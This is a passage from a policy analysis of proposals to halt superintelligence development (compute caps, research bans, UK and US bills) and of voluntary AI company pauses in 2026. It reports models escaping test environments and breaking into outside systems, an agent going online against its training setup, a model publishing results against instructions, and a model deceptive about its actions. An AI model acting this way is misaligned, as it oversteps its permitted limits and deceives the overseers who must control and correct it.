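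He then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various caps. About half could still have gone ahead if each research team had been limited either to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, or to eight H100s. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. This is 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's draft requires permission, and a single H100 could do that much computation in about 11 hours at Scher and colleagues' assumed speed. The draft's training limits would therefore not have stopped anyone from inventing the transformer.

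Barnett, also a co-author of MIRI's draft, concludes that caps on computation would probably not slow research dramatically on their own. His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing on large models, so the true amounts of computation were higher. But researchers short of chips would probably have found ways to use fewer. He also found that the computation used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding innovations that use negligible computation. A cap on a team's total computation would then have more effect than in the past. A limit on each run, like MIRI's, would have less effect than a cap on the total, since a research project can consist of many small runs.

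Gundlach and colleagues think limits on computation may slow progress substantially. The team accounted for a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data, both of which help more as training runs get larger. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from using a few ideas with more and more computation, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas. Researchers limited to small runs might also overlook a method that works well only at large scale. The evidence is indirect, however, because the largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters and the team extrapolated the results to runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

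The two papers are compatible. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but most of its benefit came later, in large training runs. MIRI's cap would leave developers enough compute to invent similar methods while limiting how much they could gain from them. But the cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, is nearly 80 times the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so a good new method could still bring large gains below it.

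Other research supports parts of both views. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some advances don't depend on large amounts of computation, but that the most important ones usually do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress in the best models to more computation, and finds that better methods matter most for models below that level. MIRI's cap would keep every new model below that level.

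The same paper finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same ability. A company could therefore improve a great deal by learning what a rival already knows, without any new research. The draft's whitelist of permitted techniques would make this harder, but inspectors would apply it only to runs above 10²² FLOP. Article VIII also bans the sharing of Banned research, but doesn't specify whether this includes unpublished methods a company developed before the agreement.

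### Free speech and earlier bans

In the US, a ban on publishing research would face a First Amendment challenge. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledges that a general ban would normally be unconstitutional. He thinks exceptions are possible because the government already restricts some dangerous knowledge.

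The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under this law, information about how to make nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without access to government files. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. The main test came in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. Only a district court had ruled on the case, and its reasoning doesn't bind other courts.

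Cryptography is a less encouraging precedent. The US controlled encryption methods as military exports until 1996. *Bernstein v. United States*, a challenge to these controls, reached an appeals court but not the Supreme Court. People often cite it to show that computer code is protected speech, although Scher considers it a weak precedent too. Courts have interfered less with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid inventors to publish or even use an invention for which they have sought a patent. The government has issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography.

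These laws are a precedent for a research ban, but governments ran the nuclear programmes and held most of the secrets from the start, whereas private companies do most AI research and much of it is already public. A court might also accept a ban on information about making one kind of weapon more readily than a ban on better ways to train a general-purpose tool.

A government could avoid part of the constitutional problem by withdrawing funding instead of forbidding speech. In 2014, the US paused government funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, but Scher stresses that it did not ban the research itself. A similar pause for AI would mostly affect universities, because the leading companies pay for their own experiments.

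Scientists have also restricted their own research. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They agreed on voluntary guidelines that prohibited some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and allowed others with precautions. The conference is a good precedent for researchers agreeing to limits before a disaster. But the biologists wanted to continue their research safely, so their guidelines resemble MIRI's Controlled class more than a ban that could last decades. They also had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

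### The line between safety and capability

A research ban could also stop work that makes AI safer. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, to make models refuse harmful requests. The same technique makes models more useful, and Barnett counts it as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues list constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, among methods that enable new capabilities.

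Article VIII contains no general exemption for safety research. Another article allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but evaluations test models and don't necessarily improve them. A method for making a general-purpose model follow instructions more reliably might also make it significantly more capable, and research on that method could then be restricted.

MIRI can't simply ban such work, because a mature science of AI alignment is among the conditions it suggests for ending the halt. The obvious solution is to class most of it as Controlled, so that researchers could continue under supervision and the division could stop a dangerous result from spreading. But officials would then have to judge research before anyone knew what it would produce. Being too strict would delay the safety work the halt is supposed to make time for, and companies would respond to lenient rulings by describing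 ordinary product research as safety research.

### Checking on researchers

Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to keep in contact with researchers in related fields, explain the rules to them and penalise violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

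The US and China would interview people who had worked on restricted topics and track their employment. They could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to do AI research. The draft cites a more generous precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A research ban would put many AI researchers out of work, and well-paid alternatives could make them less likely to join a secret project.

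How feasible a ban on AI research is depends on how many people governments would have to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and relevant hardware companies employ about a million. Millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. Two large governments seem able to interview several thousand people, but not to follow everyone who could test an idea on a few chips.

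Intelligence agencies would probably notice if hundreds of leading researchers joined a secret laboratory. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary hardware, the group their third argument is about, would be much harder to find. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and says he isn't sure it would work.

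If a developer asked permission for a run above 10²² FLOP and its code used an unfamiliar technique, inspectors would have reason to suspect that someone had broken the ban. But they would see the technique only if the developer tried to use it in a monitored run.

### Models that do the research

Article IX is written on the assumption that people do the research. MIRI's proposed agreement would let companies run their old models freely, partly because, as of August 2025, those models "don't obviously seem capable enough" to advance superintelligence substantially by doing research themselves. Much of the agreement depends on this hedged judgement. Scher and colleagues say elsewhere that governments would have to control inference too if a model could automate a substantial part of AI development.

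In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported a large increase in the work their models did on AI research. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which don't measure how much faster the research went.

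Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, offer a way to judge whether such help could make progress speed up by itself. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate if the number of researchers and the amount of training computation stayed the same. This is close to what would happen under a cap on training with no research ban. Their condition is:

return to research effort × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better methods on AI ability > 1

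Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product is above 1, each improvement in methods makes the next ones come proportionally faster. If it is below 1, methods still improve, but the rate of improvement falls over time.

To estimate this, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies Ho and colleagues' method of combining test scores. They calculate that the condition is met if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, or 60% of what is needed. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the figure has been rising.

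By this estimate, a cap on training would prevent runaway progress even if AI models continued to help with research. The cap would not stop ordinary improvements in methods, which gradually weaken a fixed threshold. The estimate also holds training computation fixed, whereas under MIRI's draft a company could move chips from training to running research models.

A company that told its models to look for better training methods would violate Article VIII, just as if it had told its staff to do so, but the violation would be hard to detect. The models' work would consist of inference, which the draft allows without limit, and small experiments, which need no permission if they use less than 10²² FLOP. Interviews and employment records would reveal little if only a handful of people ran the project.

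Scher expects verification to become much harder at that point, because inspectors would have to know what people were using models for. A request to speed up the training code for a medical image classifier can look almost the same as one for a general-purpose model. Companies already screen requests for signs of biological weapons work, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough this screening is. Screening also wouldn't cover people who run downloaded models on their own chips.

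Even the 16 H100s that the draft lets people keep undeclared could run about 11,000 copies of the 100-billion-parameter example model at Aguirre's rate for human thought, if the chips ran at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for training. At a tenth of that speed, they could run about 1,100. The copies would also need chips for their experiments, and a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may not discover much. But Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations he studied, which would leave the other eight to run the models.

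## Bans on superintelligence, defined by result

A ban can also prohibit building a certain kind of system, instead of limiting chips, training runs or research. The best-known such demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call only for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until the public strongly supports building it and there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

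A paragraph of context above the call for a prohibition defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". An AI that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but negotiated badly might meet the second definition but not the first.

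More than 71,000 people have signed the statement, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. They ask governments to prohibit only "development". A company couldn't tell from the statement whether it may start a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, apply reinforcement learning to an old model, release a new one, run a model for a month on one problem or look for better training methods. It also doesn't name anyone to decide when scientists have reached a consensus.

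### Why the signatories left it open

The institute says it aims to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, signed the statement and wrote that it is "not an actual detailed policy proposal". Scott Alexander argued that people can first show they care about a goal and work out specific plans later. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compared the statement to early calls to ban child labour, which people rightly made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

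Zvi Mowshowitz collected these replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thinks the statement rules out any action with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. That would forbid the last training run before superintelligence but not most of the work leading up to it. He points out that anyone who thinks superintelligence is many years away should expect such a ban to have little effect for now.

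Russell went further and called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". A developer could meet a safety requirement by making its system safe, but under the statement it would also have to wait for the public to agree.

### The problem of banning a result

The main objection to a ban of this kind goes as follows:

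1. The ban covers a system with certain abilities.
2. Nobody knows whether a system has those abilities until someone has built and tested it.
3. By then it's too late, because the developer may be unable to control the system.
4. Governments therefore have to forbid some earlier activity that they can recognise.
5. Developers use the same activities to make ordinary AI, so the ban would stop much more than superintelligence.

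Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, focused on the last two steps. He thought that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign" and would require a global body with a dangerous amount of power. He said he would have kept quiet about a plain call never to build superintelligence, but the safety condition worried him because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it.

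Supporters of a ban accept the third step. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British bill discussed below, wrote in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. If he is right, testing the system after it is finished would be too late.

The second step is too strong, because developers test a model repeatedly during training. A regulator could order them to stop while the model is still well below the forbidden level, although someone would have to decide how far below.

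### Margins, warning signs and intent

Suppose regulators could measure ability on a scale and wanted no model to exceed a level L. Let g be the most a model can gain between two tests, and e the most by which a test can underestimate it. A developer could then safely begin another round of training only if the latest score was at or below:

L − g − e

If L is 80, g is 5 and e is 10, training has to stop once the score passes 65. The error, e, can be large. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points when testers changed the harness, and an error of that size would lower the stopping point to 38. The scale is hypothetical, because there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to superintelligence. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is also a safety margin, but it is set in computation rather than ability.

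A regulator could also test for particular dangers without defining superintelligence. Tegmark took this position when he debated Ball on Liron Shapira's programme in November 2025, according to Metaverse Imagen's unsigned summary, *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*. Companies would have to show, for example, that a system won't teach terrorists to make biological weapons and can't overthrow the government. Tegmark compares this to drug regulation. The comparison works well for deciding what a company may sell. Unlike drugs, though, some AI systems might escape during testing, so their tests would have to start early in training.

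LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 US Senate bill that deals only with evaluation. The bill would set up a programme to assess AI systems, including any that might match people in most fields and modify themselves to avoid human control. The programme could supply the tests for a ban.

A third approach is to forbid attempts to build superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would prohibit states from developing superintelligence and would not let them even "seek to develop" it. This would apply immediately to companies that have announced superintelligence as their goal, whatever their models can do. Those companies could announce a different goal and continue the same work, so intent is a weak test on its own. The treaty also limits training. The related draft by Scher and colleagues also bans research that advances towards superintelligence.

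### *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by staff of the campaign group ControlAI, is an earlier attempt to say what would have to stop. It aims for a response to extinction risk that would work for at least 20 years and that countries would coordinate rather than have imposed on them. The blogger starship006 (2024) lists four safety conditions that the plan's policies are meant to satisfy. The table compares these conditions with the five targets.

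| Condition | What it would reach | What could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| No AIs improving AIs | Research on methods and further training, where an AI does the work; inference used for either | The same work done by people |
| No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment | Training that gives a model this ability; release and use of models that have it | Training and use of models that can't escape |
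| No unbounded AIs | Training, release and use of systems without reliable limits | Systems with known limits |
| No AIs that reach superhuman level at general tasks | Any training, large or small, that would take a model to that level | Weaker general models and, probably, superhuman AI for a single task |

Only the first condition describes an activity. The other three describe properties of a system, which a regulator would still need to measure or predict. "Unbounded" is especially difficult because it might include any general chatbot if it means that nobody can state in advance what a system can do.

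Escape is easier to test for than superintelligence, and some systems have already escaped. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Those models would fail the second condition even though they aren't superintelligent. Anthropic's models also broke into three organisations' systems during tests, but they had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner, so whether they broke out depends on how the condition is worded. The condition leaves a wide margin below superintelligence, but it would require withdrawing some of the most useful agents.

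The ban on AIs improving AIs could cover much ordinary work. When one model writes training examples for another, grades its answers or fixes a bug in its training program, an AI is arguably improving an AI. Starship006 called the conditions costly and probably unpopular. In the forum discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one commenter argued that this ban wasn't worth including because it would protect against few additional threats and put too many people off. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported how much AI research their models now do. That weakens the claim that the ban would add little protection, but strengthens the claim that it would put too many people off, because it would now disrupt far more of the companies' work.

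Another commenter thought the plan's main weakness was that governments can't easily block better algorithms by monitoring large data centres. Barnett's study of past innovations suggests that many of the experiments behind such algorithms would fit on a few chips.

### The British bill

ControlAI has since drafted legislation, which Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The group's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Being better than people at most tasks is neither necessary nor sufficient, so a system that was excellent at hacking and poor at everything else might qualify.

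The draft would make it a crime to deploy or operate such a system, or to develop one intentionally or recklessly. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would normally have to order the weights destroyed.

Most of the practical effect would come from rules on "precursors", which apply long before a system is superintelligent. The government would have to list four precursor skills:

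- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into harmful actions;
- acquiring money or credit on a scale that can buy infrastructure or staff;
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons.

A skill counts only if the AI can use it with little meaningful human direction. Work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries the same penalties. An improvement is material if an expert in AI evaluation would consider it a meaningful increase.

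This clause concerns an AI system's abilities, not its weights, so it could apply to a company that built a better hacking harness around an unchanged model, while MIRI's limits on training would not. The draft also requires rules to ensure that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't reward precursor skills, and developers would have to filter their training data.

A harder case is a company that trains a model to be better at programming and makes it better at hacking as well. The draft requires developers to manage abilities that carry over into a precursor skill such as hacking. If the model's hacking ability improved materially, a court would presume that there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. To convict the company of recklessness, the court would still have to find that the company hadn't properly considered the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable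 person wouldn't have. Since better general models tend to be better at programming, this could affect almost every leading developer. How much work the draft would stop depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write and on what courts would consider reasonable.

The draft's version of the ban on AIs improving AIs prohibits only work towards systems that carry out AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A company could therefore let models do nearly all the work if its staff approved the plan at every stage. Anthropic's figure for the research that Claude leads doesn't show whether the draft would prohibit that work. To decide, an inspector would need to know what people approved and when.

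The draft sets no limit in FLOP on training or inference. Designated suppliers of AI computing would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, where known, for what purpose. Ministers could order a company to stop an activity or restrict a system's use if one of its precursor skills was approaching a dangerous level, even if the company had broken no rule. Each order could last up to six months, and ministers could renew it. This power is the draft's nearest equivalent to an order to stop using an existing model.

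The offences apply only to activities in the UK, but an activity counts as taking place there if a substantial part of its technical or organisational steps does. They might therefore cover a laboratory whose London staff designed and managed a training run in an American data centre. They would not cover a run conducted entirely abroad, which is one reason the draft also requires the government to seek an international ban.

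The bill is unlikely to pass. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government considers it the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers are exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The second reading, the first full debate on the bill, is due on 13 November 2026 (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

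### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence much more broadly than the Future of Life Institute does. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. A model would therefore be illegal if a little fine-tuning or a better harness could bring it to that level, which gives the ban a safety margin. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".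 A model that equalled people in many fields without surpassing them would fit the summary's description but not the press release's. Both documents add a separate test for systems capable of disempowering humanity.

The ban covers development and deployment. The pause would last until a new federal department was operating and had set rules for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Casar said the bill would also immediately halt certain dangerous abilities, such as AI developing new AI in place of people. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

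The pause partly solves the timing problem, because development stops before anyone has to decide whether a system is superintelligent. But it requires a definition of "advanced AI" instead, and the sponsors' summary doesn't give one. The pause also bears out Ball's prediction that a workable ban would stop much more than superintelligence.

Andrea Miotti, who wrote the 2023 draft treaty on compute caps and now runs ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing all AI development does nothing about the threat of extinction. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence while other AI continues. His group's British draft is narrower than a general pause, but it would still restrict hacking and manipulation skills in systems far below superintelligence. It avoids stopping all advanced development only by requiring officials to separate dangerous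 improvements from ordinary ones.

### A company that only uses reinforcement learning

Suppose a company stops training larger models and improves an existing one with reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. After 12 rounds, the model outperforms human experts in most fields. The growth of post-training has shown that a company can make large gains without a bigger pre-training run.

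The company has done nothing the statement prohibits under the Future of Life Institute's stricter definition, because its model beats experts in most fields but does not significantly outperform everyone at essentially everything. The model might qualify as superintelligence under the looser definition after the twelfth round, but the statement would not have clearly required the company to stop after the eleventh. Mowshowitz's interpretation would rule out the later rounds if they had a substantial chance of leading directly to superintelligence, so someone would have to estimate that chance.

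*A Narrow Path* would probably stop the company sooner. Its limit on general intelligence applies however the model gets its abilities, so it would forbid any round that made the model superhuman at general tasks. Its ban on AIs improving AIs might apply from the first round if the company used a model to write the problems or grade the answers. If people wrote the problems and ordinary software checked the answers, the company could argue that people were improving the model. A very literal reading of the ban might also cover a model that learns from its own attempts, which would rule out all reinforcement learning.

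Under the British draft, training the model in medicine and law might be legal, but training it in programming could make it materially better at hacking, which could expose the company to prosecution well before the twelfth round. The finished model would count as superintelligent only if it could defeat British authorities and seriously damage the country's security. The American bill would probably forbid the first round if the department's rules weren't yet in place and the original model already counted as advanced AI.

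## The calls and company pauses of 2026

While lawmakers considered bans, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in 2026, though no law required it. Neither company stopped everything at once. At different times they paused internal use of a model, reinforcement learning, tool use, a release and a pre-training run. Each case gives some evidence of what a company can still do when only one activity stops.

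### Internal use stopped while training continued

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the earliest of these pauses. OpenAI had begun limited internal use of a model that was trained to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company withdrew access after the model took actions nobody had authorised. In one case, the model published its results on a public website despite instructions to post them only in the company's internal chat.

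OpenAI kept training the model as part of the repair. The company had found that its models failed to retain instructions during long sessions, so it trained this one to do so. It also wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that can interrupt a session. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post. An order against all further training of existing models would have prevented part of this repair.

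The pause came too late to contain one of the model's discoveries. The model had found a better way to train a small language model and published it as an entry in a public contest to train one in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. A ban on research would face the same difficulty, because people would still know a method after officials switched off the model that found it.

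### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

OpenAI first restricted inference after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. As it explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused runs in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". Read literally, that wording excludes models OpenAI was training only for research.

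OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. It was also responding to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without a person guiding each step. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The technology site tbreak pointed out that the pause didn't cover inference, so customers could keep using existing models.

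The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Four days later, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A compute threshold would instead have stopped the large run and allowed the small ones. OpenAI's main concern was the security of the environment around each run, which is reasonable because even a short training run can be dangerous if the model is already good at hacking and can reach the internet.

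OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the run. The delayed run was for future versions of Astra, so the delay did not make the released version less capable. Once a model is nearly finished, a halt to new RL mostly delays its successor. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the released version was built on OpenAI's largest training run to date, with more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release to add protections.

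Anthropic's pause was narrower. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. An RL environment is a set of tasks a model trains on, along with the tools it may use and the software that scores it. A company can close some environments and keep training the same model in others, such as mathematics problems that need no tools. Halting evaluations, unlike halting training, means the company learns less about how dangerous its models are.

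By the end of September, OpenAI wanted a standing requirement as well as pauses after accidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL, and not internal or external deployment, so under these guidelines alone a company could deploy a finished model without further documentation.

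### The September pause on tool use

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline during training contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. It planned to resume after confirming that it had closed the gap that let the agent get online and attacking its own system to look for other gaps.

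The scope of this pause depends on what "with tool-use" modifies. If it applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of those models, including pre-training. If it also applies to training and evaluation, pre-training could have continued, because a model doesn't use tools while it learns to predict text. Exame took the pause to mean training with tools in *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026). It also reported that OpenAI hadn't specified which other models were affected or whether the pause went beyond tools with internet access.

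According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI later announced that it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. This fits the narrower reading because it doesn't mention pre-training, but it doesn't settle the question. The pause evidently didn't stop OpenAI from launching products, since it released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at the end of September.

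A limit on tool use stops a model from running code, searching the web or operating other software, but it doesn't restrict training or the computation the model can use to answer. This can severely restrict a company that relies on agents for research, because an agent without tools can suggest an experiment but not run it. The September pause may therefore have slowed AI-run research more than any of the other pauses, even though OpenAI adopted it to keep agents off the internet.

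### A cancelled release and a late pre-training run

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview. OpenAI said the training pause didn't cover this model.

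OpenAI kept the model from customers but hoped to train the same base model further with RL and develop later GPT-6 models from it. A ban only on release would also have allowed that work. Altman described the decision as normal business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. By that description it is hardly a pause, and it has no end date, since OpenAI dropped this version and moved on to the next.

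Anthropic postponed pre-training, a much earlier stage of development. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began, and was not responding to an incident. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

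The models already on sale stayed available, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Smaller-scale research also continued. Amodei expected that research to make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). If methods improve threefold a year, the rate MIRI used for its treaty, six weeks of research would make a January run as good as a November run that used about 14% more computation. The overhang from a delay this short is small, but it could grow, because Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

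*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, the delay would use up 12% to 23% of a US company's lead over China if Chinese developers kept their pace.

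Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled this back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The November delay applied to a single run, and nothing obliges the company to delay the next one.

### Choosing what to stop after a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed a more systematic approach in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

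1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related activities.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous abilities and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 partly resemble this scheme, since the company stopped some activities, investigated, added precautions and resumed. But most of the pauses were prompted by accidents rather than failed tests, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe enough to continue. Coordination between developers was also weak. OpenAI said it had made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*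 (2026).

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, let a single auditor test all their models, or be legally required to pause. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman talked to his staff in September about coordinating a pause with rival laboratories. Such an agreement could conflict with antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett considered one of the main obstacles. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a shared standards body for early 2027. That body might one day act as the single auditor.

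The scheme depends heavily on which activities developers stop in step 2. OpenAI generally stopped the activity in which it had noticed the problem. It stopped internal use when a model misbehaved during that use, stopped RL and tool use when agents escaped during research, and cancelled the release when a finished model deceived its users in tests. This limited the disruption and let the company continue the training it needed to fix the problems.

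A pause that ends when engineers have repaired the test environment works less well if the danger lies in what the model has learned to do. A more secure environment makes it harder for the model to escape, but the model is still just as good at hacking, and the next RL run may make it better. MIRI and PauseAI want to stop abilities from growing, so in their view such a pause deals with only part of the problem.

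### What the two calls would slow

The year's two best-known calls from inside the companies have similar titles but different scopes. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by AI company employees in July, concerns automated AI development, in which models do the work of building their successors. A slowdown limited to this would affect research on methods, and any training and inference that a model uses to improve AI. It needn't affect a chatbot's customers or a very large pre-training run that people designed.

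In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing overall AI progress enough for safety to keep up. The news agency ANI reported three steps: outside evaluators working within each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these steps is a halt to a specific activity. A company could slow down by spacing out its releases, shrinking its RL runs or delaying pre-training, and could do any one of these without restricting the other activities.

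His second essay is more specific and outlines US legislation under which companies would assess the risks before they train a frontier model or deploy it internally. According to Mathur, regulators could then block commercial releases as well as internal training and use. That would give governments power over three of the activities that companies paused voluntarily in 2026. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

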